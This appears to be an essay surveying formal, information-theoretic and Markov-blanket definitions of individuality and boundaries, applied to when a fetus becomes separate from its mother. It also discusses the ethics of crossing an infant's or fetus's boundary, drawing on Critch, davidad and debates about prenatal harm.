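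Let S be the state of the system and E the state of its environment, with a prime for the next time step. Together, S and E provide I(S′; S, E) bits about the system's next state. The chain rule of information theory divides this total in two ways:

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S)

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E)

The two lines differ over information that the system and the environment both contain. The upper line credits it to the system and the lower one to the environment. Krakauer and colleagues give names to three of the terms:

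- Organismal individuality, A* = I(S′; S)
- Colonial individuality, A = I(S′; S | E)
- Environmental determination, nC = I(S′; E | S)

They then split the total more finely, into four parts: information that only the system has, information that only the environment has, information that both share, and "complementary" information that appears only when we know both states together. A* is the system's own information plus the shared part, A is the system's own plus the complementary part, and nC is the environment's own plus the complementary part. Mathematicians still disagree about how to define the four parts, but invented cases with one on/off variable for the system and one for the environment make the differences clear.

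| How the system's next state arises | Kind of information | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It repeats the system's present state, and the environment is unrelated | The system's own | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| It copies the environment, which is unrelated to the system's present state | The environment's own | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| The system and environment always match, and the next state repeats them | Shared | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
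| Each is an independent coin toss, and the next state is "on" only if they match | Complementary | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A fetus whose cycle of rest and activity follows its mother's daily rhythm is close to the third row, because its own state and hers both predict what it will do next. A* attributes the rhythm entirely to the fetus, whereas A attributes none of it to the fetus. Krakauer and colleagues would not see this as a contradiction, because they propose the two measures for detecting different forms of life. A* suits organisms that have absorbed information about their surroundings through evolution or learning. A suits loose groupings, such as many microbes, whose order depends on continuing exchange with the environment. In their simulation of two interacting units, colonial individuality grew as the joint effect of system and environment was strengthened. Organismal individuality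 disappeared, except where the system also depended strongly on its own past. A developing child may move in the opposite direction, but nobody has calculated either measure for one.

Even with a single measure, it is unclear what "half separate" means. At the midpoint of the slow version of the invented pregnancy, ρ is halfway through its fall, but infiltration has already dropped by 83%. A degree lets us put one system's stages in order, but equal steps on its scale are not necessarily equal steps in separateness.

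A* and A also make it hard to locate the edge of a system, because they never fall when we add variables to it. We could start with the fetus and add the placenta, the mother and then her house without lowering either measure. Krakauer and colleagues point this out and say that a precise boundary would need a penalty for size, or a threshold at which to stop adding. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* builds on their work with a stricter rule, which counts a group of species as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and if any addition makes the prediction worse. This rule needs a measure that, unlike A* and A, can fall as the system grows.

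Environmental determination can fall or rise, which makes it more useful for comparing possible edges. Let F be the fetus without its placenta, L the placenta and M the rest of the mother's body, and ignore everything else. Applied to these, the formula that Krakauer and colleagues derive for an expanding system gives

nC(fetus with placenta) = nC(fetus alone) − I(F′; L | F) + I(L′; M | F, L, F′)

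When we include the placenta in the system, we subtract the term for its influence on the fetus, which has become internal, and add the term for the mother's influence on the placenta, which now comes from outside. Including the placenta therefore makes the system more self-determined only if the placenta influences the fetus more than the mother influences the placenta, as measured by these terms. In principle, physiologists could test this for each surface where someone might draw the fetus's edge.

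Researchers would have to decide in advance which divisions into system and environment to test. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that a set of n variables has 2ⁿ − 2 such divisions. For twenty variables, that is more than a million.

A high score also doesn't show that something is alive, since a boulder that keeps its scratches carries information forward very well. Krakauer and colleagues accept that an adaptive individual also needs a mechanism such as homeostasis to correct its own errors.

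### Several degrees at once

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) treats self-maintenance and self-repair as central and replaces the single degree with four conditions. It uses "constraint" to mean a relatively lasting structure that channels a faster process, as an enzyme channels a reaction.

| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Produces and maintains the constraints it needs to continue, while matter and energy pass through it | Order that doesn't maintain its own constraints |
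| Goal-directedness | Steers back toward states that keep it viable when something disturbs it | A goal assigned from outside, or a drift into equilibrium |
| Agency | Uses its internal organization to adjust its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen | Fixed feedback on variables that someone else chose |
| Open-endedness | Rebuilds the range of things that it can sense, do or treat as relevant | Adjusting settings within a fixed range |

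López-Díaz and Gershenson place these conditions in a partial order. One system ranks above another if it has everything the other has and something more. If each has something the other lacks, the two are not ranked. A virus, for example, replicates and evolves, but only with machinery that its host maintains, so López-Díaz and Gershenson don't place it on the main route from autonomy to open-endedness.

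Development produces such pairs too. An infant born at 21 weeks who lives on a ventilator no longer depends on its mother's circulation. A fetus on the last day of a full-term pregnancy still does, but its lungs are ready to work. Any single scale would have to rank one of them as more separate. A profile records both facts and lets us say that there is no answer to which one is.

The proposal also includes a way to gather the evidence. Investigators specify the phenomenon, timescale and boundary, list the constraints that the phenomenon depends on, and record which of these come from outside. They then interrupt each constraint and watch whether the organization restores it, replaces it or works around it. They score every constraint from 0 to 1 for how well the evidence shows that it matters, that the system regenerates it, and that nothing outside keeps supplying it. López-Díaz and Gershenson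 deliberately keep the scores as a list instead of adding them up.

A claim of autonomy is weaker if an experimenter or a host supplies the constraint. A fetus would probably score high for its skin, which it repairs itself, and low for its steady temperature, which its mother maintains. This standard is stricter than Critch's, which allows any dependence that runs through the passive boundary. It may be too strict if we apply it to every constraint, because a newborn in a cold room can't keep itself warm for long either.

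They suggest a separate measure for agency. We first predict a system's next action from its present sensations, its surroundings, its history and how close it is to failing. We then add the internal variables that may stand for possible futures and see how much the prediction improves. Improvement alone is weak evidence, so they also want to see that disrupting those variables damages the system's ability to act for its own survival more than a general injury of the same size would.

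The measures are a plan for experiments, not results, and a profile of scores doesn't give a date at which separateness begins. A court that has to decide whether something is one being or two must still choose which scores matter and how high they have to be. That choice is again a threshold, though the court can at least see from the profile what the threshold leaves out.

### How relabelling can turn a leak into a perception

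All these methods require someone to assign variables to the system, the boundary or the environment, and infiltration is especially sensitive to that choice. Take a system that consists of the viscera V and the active boundary A, and treat the passive boundary P and environment E as its surroundings. By the chain rule,

I(V′, A′; P, E | V, A) = I(V′, A′; P | V, A) + I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

The left side is Krakauer and colleagues' environmental determination for this system. On the right, the first term is the influence that P registers, which we can call perception, and the second is infiltration. If we move a variable from E to P, the total stays the same and only its division between perception and infiltration changes.

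Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the glucose level in the placenta provides 1.2 bits about how much insulin the fetus will make next, and that nothing else outside the fetus adds to the prediction. If P includes only the fetus's skin and sense organs, all 1.2 bits are infiltration and the boundary looks poor. Adding the placenta's glucose level to P reduces infiltration to zero and makes the boundary look perfect, even though nothing about the fetus, the placenta or the mother has changed.

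Someone could do the same for almost anything, including half of an uncut chick blastoderm. A low figure is therefore weak evidence unless there is an independent reason for choosing P, such as evidence that the system builds and repairs the structures in P. This criterion gives a fair reason to include the placenta, because most of it grows from the embryo.

Environmental determination avoids the trick, because moving a variable from E to P doesn't affect it. But it has the opposite fault of counting all perception as dependence. A person who looks before crossing the road would score as less individual than one who doesn't. Krakauer and colleagues recognize that a system with no environmental determination would be completely insensitive to its surroundings and could hardly be adaptive. We would learn more from reporting perception and infiltration together, with a list of what P contains,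 than from either figure alone.

### Boundaries around things that move and grow

A developing body raises a further problem, because different variables describe it as it grows. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* uses the same functions to extract V, A, P and E from the state of the world at every time step. Critch doesn't discuss growth, but an exact factorization restricts it. In a world of ten cells that are each on or off, an embryo might occupy two cells and the newborn it becomes might occupy six. For each state of the embryo, the other eight cells can be in 256 arrangements. For each state of the newborn, the other four can be in only 16. An exact factorization can't represent this growth, because it pairs every state of the system with the same set of environments, which would require the two numbers to be equal.

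Critch could reserve spare variables in V for later growth, but some of the matter that will make up the newborn is still food the mother hasn't eaten. Counting that food as part of the embryo from the start would defeat the purpose of a boundary. Alternatively, V could cover only selected features, such as heart rate. Critch would then have to assign the rest of the body to E and define a value for heart rate before the embryo has a heart.

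Movement makes it hard to define an agent's boundary with a Markov blanket, even when the agent's size stays constant. The decision theorist Abram Demski reported an argument for this by Sam Eisenstat, which starts from a detailed physical model whose variables describe what is at each place at each time. A Markov blanket in such a model is a fixed set of variables, but an agent responds to its surroundings, so it ends up in different places in different possible histories. No fixed set of places and times therefore contains the whole agent and nothing else in every history. The same problem arises for a fetus that turns head down in one history and stays head up in another.

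Waiting to see which way the agent goes doesn't help, because a blanket is defined by the model's probabilities before the outcome is known. Once we know the value of every variable, there is nothing left to predict, and any set of variables would qualify as a blanket. We could instead build a model with one variable that represents the agent wherever it goes, but we would have to identify the agent first, so we would no longer need a blanket to do that.

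John Wentworth replied that this idea of a blanket is too narrow. He said a blanket can be any quantity we can calculate from the state of the world, not only a set of variables from the original model, as long as it makes the inside and outside independent. One example is the temperature of the fetus's skin, wherever that skin happens to be. He still thought Eisenstat's argument showed that we lack an account of where the agent is. Demski added that the wider definition may not support the distinction Critch wants to draw between influence that goes in and influence that comes out, because such a quantity has no fixed place in a diagram of causes.

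The reply works better for a moving adult than for an embryo, because we can follow an adult's skin from place to place. An embryo has no skin in the first week after fertilization, so we need another reason to say that a cluster of cells and a later newborn are stages of one thing.

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, calls the general version of this the problem of identity. Many methods identify the structures present at each moment and then have to match them from one moment to the next. Matching is easy for a pattern that drifts alone across a grid. When two similar patterns collide, it is often unclear which of the earlier ones, if either, has survived. The reverse problem arises when an embryo splits into twins, because it is unclear which twin, if either, is the original embryo.

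Biehl requires a definition to allow for things that have several parts, that exchange their parts over time, and that could have been different or absent if history had gone another way. A fixed set of variables fails the last requirement, since the same variables exist in every possible history and only their values differ. Biehl therefore looks for entities among patterns that extend through both space and time, so that no matching is necessary. A pattern x counts as an entity if, for every way of dividing it into parts x₁, x₂ and so on,

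p(x) / [p(x₁) · p(x₂) · …] > 1

Each part has to make the rest more probable. If two parts each occur with probability 0.1 and occur together with probability 0.05, the ratio of their joint probability to the product of their separate probabilities is 5. For unrelated parts, the ratio is 1. Biehl points out that half a soap bubble lasts only for an instant, and that we rarely see an arm without the rest of a body.

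This is a promising way to link an embryo with a newborn, because the embryo makes the newborn far more probable even though they share very little matter. But a fetus also makes it practically certain that there is a mother around it, so the pattern formed by mother and fetus together might pass the test too. So might an early embryo combined with either of the twins it becomes. Biehl leaves open whether entities may overlap, but notes that his definition of perception gives a unique result only if they don't. He applied the measure only to systems of two variables, because the number of possible divisions makes it impractical for large ones.

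### Labels that change over time

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) gives up the fixed division. Its algorithm uses data on many small elements, such as particles, and labels each one as internal, boundary or environment at each moment. An element's label can change, but an element moving between internal and environment has to be part of the boundary in between, much as an oxygen molecule passes through the placenta on its way from the mother's blood to the fetus's.

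One test used a flame travelling along a fuse. No piece of the fuse belongs to the flame for long, and critics had used flames as examples of things without a Markov blanket. In the most common result, the algorithm labelled the burning zone as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary, and it followed the flame until the flame went out. Some runs gave less sensible results, such as labelling the burned part of the fuse as the object, but these fitted the data less well.

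The algorithm can divide the same system in more than one way. Newton's cradle is a row of hanging balls in which a ball swinging in at one end knocks a ball out at the other. In the most common solution, the object was whichever ball was swinging, so the label jumped from one end to the other. In another, the resting balls were the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Beck and Ramstead observe that people also see the cradle in both ways.

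They concede that a Markov blanket alone can't settle which things should count as objects, because there are far too many blankets. They therefore add a principle of simplicity and prefer the labels that give the most compact description of the whole system. They don't claim that these labels have any deeper metaphysical significance. The labels divide the system for the purpose of prediction, so a doctor who wants to predict a fetus's growth could end up with different labels from one who wants to predict its movements.

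Their simulated cell is the closest of their tests to development. Particles that began as a random soup gathered into a nucleus and a membrane, and the membrane later grew rotating extensions while the nucleus tightened. The algorithm could identify up to eleven objects and used five: the disordered soup, the simple membrane, the complex membrane, the loose nucleus and the tight nucleus. It tracked the changes well, but it treated the early and late nucleus as two objects. If applied to a human pregnancy, it might report that an embryo vanishes and a fetus appears, which would describe the stages well without showing whether one individual passed through them.

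### Why observation alone is not enough

Other researchers have tried to find boundaries in data without specifying in advance where they are. Hallgren, in *Markov Blanket Discovery via Minimum Cut*, treats variables as points in a network, links each pair by the amount of information they share, and looks for the division into two parts that severs the least shared information. In an invented cell with three internal variables, two in the membrane and three outside, the best cut groups the membrane with the inside. It severs 1.8 bits, compared with 2.2 bits for a cut that groups the membrane with the outside. Both sums omit a 0.2-bit link in Hallgren's table, so the correct figures are 2.0 and 2.4, but the first cut is still the smaller.

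The method is fast, but it isn't a general way to find Markov blankets. Because it compares variables two at a time, it can completely miss complementary information. In the example of the two coin tosses, the tosses together determine the system's next state, but neither toss alone shares any information with that state, so the method would detect no connection.

In 2025 Gunnar Zarncke built an algorithm that checks the blanket condition itself. It starts with unlabelled measurements taken over time, discards variables that hardly change, and groups the rest by how much information they share. It then tests whether each group has a boundary that screens it off from everything else, allowing a small leak. If any group fails, the algorithm repeats the process with fewer groups. Zarncke ran it on simulated agents, simple controllers in a common environment.

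Agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted soon merged into one. Zarncke thought this was reasonable, since they were not independent. He concluded that the boundary of a working agent lies where the agent can respond usefully to its inputs, and that it doesn't have to be perfectly tight. Agents that did exactly the same thing, such as solar panels reacting to the same sunlight, also merged. Variables that rarely changed during the recording often ended up in the wrong category.

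All three errors would matter in a pregnancy. Mother and fetus share oxygen and glucose, identical twins in one womb react to many of the same events, and some of the conditions the fetus most depends on hardly vary. An algorithm of this kind might well report a single system until birth. That result would be weak evidence that the fetus is part of its mother, because the same algorithm would also merge two separate animals that drink from one small pool.

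A common objection to all such methods is that you can't learn how a system would respond to events that never happen just by watching it. One critic of Critch's definition imagined applying it to a self-sustaining pattern in an artificial world. If the world contains nothing else, many ways of dividing it have low infiltration by accident. To find the division that matters, we have to include histories in which the pattern survives a threat, but then we need a reason for including some threats and not others. The critic proposed starting from the mechanisms in that world and intervening on them, as Kenton and colleagues' test for agents does.

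Doubrovinski proves a version of this point using two worlds that look exactly alike at every step. Each contains two identical, motionless copies of a pattern. In one world, nothing done to the first copy can ever affect the second. In the other, every cell has an additional hidden component whose value moves steadily to the right. This component is zero everywhere, but if it were changed in the first copy, the change would later reach the second. The copies are therefore independent in one world and connected in the other, but no measure based only on what actually occurs can distinguish the two worlds.

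Recording which interventions have effects, and where, is also not enough. Doubrovinski constructs two more worlds with the same history and the same pattern of effects. In one, a moving pattern carries any change forward intact, while in the other it reduces the change to a single bit per cell at the first step. A test of separateness therefore has to include interventions and measure how much information gets through.

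Researchers can do only a little of this with a human fetus. They can play a sound or give the mother a sugary drink and record the response, which tests one channel at a time. Very premature birth is a much larger intervention, but it changes the supply of oxygen, warmth, food and hormones at once. López-Díaz and Gershenson warn that such "fat-handed" interventions, which alter several things together, can suggest dependencies that aren't there. An artificial womb allows finer tests, at least in lambs. An experimenter can remove the mother while keeping the fluid and the flow through the cord, then change the oxygen, the temperature or a single hormone, one at a time.

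## What respecting a boundary means while it is still forming

Experimenters learn about boundaries by interfering with them, and some writers also ask when that interference is wrong. These writers hope to state part of what agents owe one another in terms of boundaries rather than preferences. Most of their examples are adults, nations or single cells, whose boundaries already work. An infant, whose boundaries are still forming, can't refuse an injection or find its own food, and how it will make decisions later depends partly on what other people do to it now.

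### Crossing a boundary and violating it

Living systems sometimes open their boundaries to each other. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch gives the example of Alex and Bailey, two paramecia, which are single-celled organisms that can exchange DNA. Alex's decision rule leads it to open its boundary. If Alex does this without disrupting Bailey's decision rule, and that rule leads Bailey to open its boundary too, the DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. By implication, the same DNA would violate the boundary if Alex forced its way in or first disabled whatever Bailey uses to decide.

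This test doesn't require speech or stated consent, so it could apply to an infant. Critch connects it with respect for autonomy, meaning the ability to make decisions. He also speculates that living systems in colonies tend to develop standard ways of respecting boundaries, because these help them interact to mutual benefit. Standards that arise this way would give an infant little protection, since it has almost nothing to bargain with.

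A decision rule can also accept something harmful. A commenter on Chris Lakin's post *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* points out that cells let in some viruses much as they take in nutrients, and asks why only the virus's entry is a violation if we can't appeal to preferences. Similarly, an infant will swallow honey as readily as milk, although honey can contain spores that cause botulism in the first year of life. Critch could answer that the poisoned infant's decision rule soon stops working. But then respecting a boundary depends on both whether the rule allowed the crossing and what happens afterward.

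### davidad's definition of piercing

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) wants a definition of boundaries precise enough to constrain an AI system. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin, 2024), he says he wants to formalize rules against doing harm and disrespecting autonomy. His most ambitious goal is to formalize a rule against excluding humans from cooperation.

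His definition, which he gave in a comment under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, uses several models. A detailed physical model shows what would happen with and without a particular act. A simpler model divides the world into a person's inside, boundary and environment, and allows influence to pass only through the boundary. Another model has the same divisions but lets any part affect any other. The important quantity is

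gap = error of the model with the boundary − error of the best model without that restriction

An act pierces the boundary if it makes this gap larger than it would otherwise have been.

davidad tried the definition on a list of cases from another commenter. Distracting someone by talking is probably not piercing, because sound normally reaches people through their senses, but a sound that damages the person would be. Enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably is, because the simple model assumes that people can walk out into the street. If the person is already a prisoner, adding more concrete makes no difference. Giving someone free food is probably not piercing if they have the usual control over whether to accept it. Keeping a cure from a dying person definitely isn't, because he doesn't count leaving out a helpful act as having an effect. Another commenter questioned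 whether this could be right when the disease itself is about to violate the boundary.

The prisoner case has an odd consequence: the less a person can do, the fewer ways there are to pierce their boundary. A newborn, for example, can't walk anywhere, so shutting it in a room hardly changes what the model predicts it will do.

davidad doesn't analyse the gap any further. But if we measure error in bits and consider only influence on the person, information theory divides it into two parts:

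gap = infiltration + misfit

Misfit is the extra error from using a model whose decision rule is worse than the best rule based on the person's own state and boundary. It can stay small for an adult with settled habits, but an infant can change so much within weeks that a model of its behaviour no longer fits.

### Four things adults do to infants

Neither Critch nor davidad discusses the following cases, so the verdicts are inferences from their definitions.

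| Case | Critch's test | davidad's test |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding an infant | No violation if it sucks and swallows | Probably no piercing, if the infant has the usual control |
| Leaving it unfed | No verdict, because nothing crosses | No piercing, because withholding help doesn't count |
| Vaccinating it | A violation if it resists | Piercing in the short run, perhaps not over a year |
| Teaching it | No violation if its decision rule includes how it learns | Depends on the model and on which kinds of teaching are usual |

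A healthy newborn controls whether milk enters its body by turning towards it, sucking, and turning away when it has had enough. An infant born extremely early can't yet take all its food this way, so doctors drip nutrients into a vein, and these cross the boundary without the infant accepting or refusing them. davidad's condition about "typical" control doesn't settle this case, because it depends on whether "typical" refers to adults, who usually have a choice about food, or to infants born this early, who don't.

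Both definitions do worst when an infant is left unfed. A rule that ignores omissions may do little harm to an adult, who can usually find food, but an infant whom nobody feeds will die. One critic of Lakin's post predicted that, for any definition of a membrane, it would be easy to describe ways to destroy an agent without piercing its membrane. Neglecting an infant is a simple example. The line between acting and omitting is also hard to draw when a parent has fed a child for months and then stops. Stopping makes the child worse off if the baseline is continued feeding, but if the baseline is never having fed the child, the parent has only withheld help.

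Vaccinating an infant who pulls its arm away from the needle is a violation by Critch's test, because the infant is not opening its boundary. Taking a splinter out of a struggling child is a violation for the same reason.

davidad's test depends on the period we consider. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an injection adds 2 bits of error over a few days and a case of measles would add 500. If the vaccine removes a 1% chance of catching measles within a year, it prevents 5 bits of error on average, so over the year it doesn't pierce the boundary. If the chance is 0.1%, it prevents only half a bit and does pierce it. The risk of measles is relevant to whether a doctor should vaccinate an infant, but not to whether a needle has gone through its skin.

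In one of Critch's examples of a decision rule, an agent updates on what it perceives, stores the result internally and then chooses an action. If a child follows such a rule, learning changes its internal state but not the rule, so any lesson that arrives through the senses is consistent with the rule. By this standard, parents respect a child's boundary both when they teach it to talk and when they teach it to be terrified of strangers.

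On davidad's test, whether a boundary has been respected depends on what the model includes. Suppose a simple model predicts that an infant will reach for an offered cup 20% of the time. After a month of practice with a caregiver, the infant reaches 90% of the time, but without the practice the rate would still be 20%. The misfit is now about 1.65 bits per offer, so the practice has pierced the boundary, even though everything the infant learned came through its eyes and hands. If the model instead describes how infants learn from practice, the same month produces no misfit.

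davidad calls psychological influence a weak point of the boundary concept. He would accept influence that fits typical human interaction, but he recognizes that ordinary advertising is already bad. One of his suggestions is to forbid autonomous superhuman AI systems from communicating with people at all. That might protect an adult from an AI system, but a caregiver can't protect an infant in the same way, because a child needs other people's language in order to learn to speak.

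A comment under *boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* (Lakin, 2024) describes membranes as filters that an agent sets for itself, and notes that manipulation can lead the agent to let harmful things in. We can compare an adult's filter before and after the influence, but a young child is still acquiring its first filter, largely from the people who teach it. If the child later approves of how it was taught, that is weak evidence that the teaching was good, because the teaching may also have shaped what the child approves of.

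### What an infant needs from other people

davidad accepts that boundaries don't cover all of safety. Even destroying someone's entire food supply would almost surely not count as piercing, so he adds positive goals, such as providing clean water and food and keeping the atmosphere hospitable. With these additions, leaving an infant unfed is a failure to meet a separate duty. But an adult can manage with food in a cupboard, whereas an infant needs someone to bring it, keep it warm and respond when it cries. The list of duties gets longer as the child gets younger, and the boundary plays no part in justifying any of them.

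Critch's condition that the environment be hospitable covers some dependence on others, and he suggests that it could define an organism's niche. An infant's niche consists largely of its caregivers, so if they stop feeding it, its environment no longer meets the condition, and we can identify the problem without a separate list of goods. But Critch is describing what survival requires, which doesn't establish who has a duty to provide it.

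In *boundary violations vs boundary dissolution*, Lakin distinguishes acts that violate a boundary from acts that destroy it. Injecting someone with harmless saline violates their boundary, while injecting a deadly poison dissolves it, and he thinks preventing dissolution matters more. By this distinction, a vaccination is at worst a violation, whereas starvation ends in dissolution. A commenter adds that repeated violations, such as several forced saline injections every day, might together amount to dissolution. But an infant in neonatal intensive care may need frequent needles and tubes to stay alive, so we can't judge its treatment by how often its boundary is crossed.

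Adults can consent to having a boundary crossed. davidad gives the example of a patient who consents to surgery for a tumour, and warns that an "overzealous" protector of boundaries would stop the surgeon. He hopes that Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" will solve this problem, though he doesn't yet see how to work out the mathematics. An infant can't consent, so any protocol for infants has to let someone else decide.

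The Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of ethical principles for research that Critch recommends on autonomy, says that the capacity for self-determination matures during a person's life, and that respect for the immature may require protecting them. Under these principles, researchers should let a child make whatever choices the child is able to make, and should also get permission from someone who is likely to understand the child's situation and act in the child's interest.

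This suggests a rule for raising children, though none of the boundary writers discussed here states one. A caregiver, who already filters much of what reaches an infant, would decide matters the child can't yet manage and hand over each one as the child becomes able to manage it. A two-year-old might control how much it eats many years before it controls its own medical treatment. The caregiver's decisions would respect the forming boundary if they left the child better able to make and carry out decisions later. This rule allows feeding the child, vaccinating it and teaching it to talk, but forbids leaving it unfed or teaching it to be terrified.

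The rule has two drawbacks. Someone has to judge which abilities matter, and this brings back the disputes about values that Critch hoped to avoid by using boundaries. The caregiver also judges when the child is ready, and may have reasons to hold on to control for too long.

### Harm that reaches a fetus through its mother

A pregnant person supplies the fetus with her own body, and she has a boundary too. Many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, so that pushing someone into a river is worse than failing to pull them out. *Can You Do Harm to Your Fetus?* (Kingma and Woollard, 2024) asks how this distinction applies to pregnancy. *Non-Standard Doing of Harm Without a Justificatory Bypass* (Reed and Hershenov, 2026) criticizes their answer.

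Kingma and Woollard object to what they call the "justificatory bypass". People take it when they move directly from a bad outcome for the fetus to condemning the pregnant woman, relying on the ordinary rule against doing harm and never asking what she in particular owes the fetus. As their critics present it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A woman who doesn't take prenatal vitamins does not do harm by this. At most she allows it.
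2. Her body is also a barrier that protects the fetus. She resembles a driver whose car is shielding someone from danger and who drives it away because she needs to get to hospital. The driver allows harm rather than doing it, partly because the car is hers.
3. A woman who drinks alcohol contaminates the barrier. Her drinking affects the fetus only because the fetus is using her body, so this is not a standard case of doing harm either.
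4. The ordinary rule against doing harm therefore doesn't apply automatically, and anyone who condemns her has to argue for a more specific obligation.

Kingma and Woollard think a pregnant woman has special obligations to her fetus, at least while she intends to continue the pregnancy. But these obligations may have limits. In an earlier paper, *Motherhood and Mistakes about Defeasible Duties*, Woollard argues that having a moral reason to benefit one's child is not the same as having a duty to do so.

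The third step attracts the strongest objections. David Hershenov imagines a modern Medici who has built up a tolerance to arsenic and poisons an enemy by giving him a blood transfusion he needs. She supports him with her body and plainly harms him. Hershenov argues that a woman's body never protected the fetus from the alcohol she drinks, so drinking it is unlike withdrawing protection. A commenter, Kurt B., cites thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that can cause serious birth defects after a single dose. It would be strange to say that a woman who knowingly took it had only allowed the harm.

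These examples show that someone can do harm through a barrier they own. They don't refute the more modest claim that such harm differs from harming a stranger and needs its own justification. Phil Reed charitably reads the argument as making this modest claim. He thinks it may then be sound, though it would show very little about whether the woman's behaviour is closer to doing harm or allowing it.

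Reed and Hershenov also doubt that the bypass is common. When people say that a behaviour "harms" a fetus, they may mean only that it leads to harm, as they do when they say that parents harm children by not vaccinating them. Reed and Hershenov think people already judge a woman who causes fetal alcohol syndrome less severely than a drunk driver who injures an unrelated child just as badly. That would suggest most people notice the difference Kingma and Woollard accuse them of missing. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the driver also endangers everyone else on the road.

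Hershenov's other main objection is that a woman who becomes pregnant through voluntary sex is responsible for the fetus's dependence on her. He argues by analogy that if he took Reed to a place where only he could supply food and then refused to feed him, he would be doing more than failing to help a stranger. Stephen Kershnar doubts that such responsibility creates a duty to help. He describes a man whose first, unpredictable epileptic fit injures someone, and asks why it should matter if the man had had some slight warning. Reed points out that Kingma and Woollard could treat this exchange as support for their view, because anyone who argues from responsibility is no longer taking the bypass.

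davidad's definition would lead back to the bypass if someone applied it to a fetus. Going without vitamins would be an omission, so it couldn't pierce the fetus's boundary. Heavy drinking probably would, because alcohol alters the fetus's development without going through its senses. As davidad wants boundaries to support prohibitions, a measured effect on the fetus would lead directly to a rule against what the woman does. Enforcing that rule would mean controlling what she takes into her own body, and the definition doesn't include a way to weigh her boundary against the fetus's.

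### Separateness and moral status

Even an agreed date for when a fetus becomes separate wouldn't settle how much it matters morally. A bacterium has a working boundary, and few people think it has a right to life. In *Protecting Future Children from In‐Utero Harm*, Wilkinson, Skene and colleagues (2016) argue that there is a case for the law to prevent serious prenatal injury, even if the fetus has no moral status, to protect the child who will later live with the injury. They note that the law generally doesn't intervene during pregnancy, although a child born alive may sue for an injury suffered in the womb.

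Philosophers have also drawn opposite conclusions from the parthood view. Writing for BMJ, Arjun Devanesan reports that James Robinson thinks it favours a pro-choice position on abortion, while Hershenov thinks it undermines important pro-choice arguments. Devanesan's paper, *Ethical implications of the mereology of pregnancy* (2026), explains how this can happen. Arguments about pregnancy often compare it with a more familiar case, and a view about parts and wholes affects which comparisons work.

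His example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's story of a person who is kidnapped and wakes up with their circulation connected to that of a famous violinist with failing kidneys. Thomson argues that the person may disconnect themselves, even though the violinist needs the connection for nine months. If a fetus is part of the pregnant woman, the comparison with pregnancy fits less well, because we don't usually think that parts of our bodies need our permission to be there. Someone who accepts this view can still defend Thomson's conclusion, but would need another argument.

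davidad's project begins with a judgement about moral status. He agreed with Lakin that the boundaries he has in mind are mainly those around moral patients, or beings that matter for their own sake, and that these are chiefly humans. A comment under *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* suggests that people may have to choose some boundaries according to their own preferences, and includes the question of when a fetus or baby gets its own among the hard cases.
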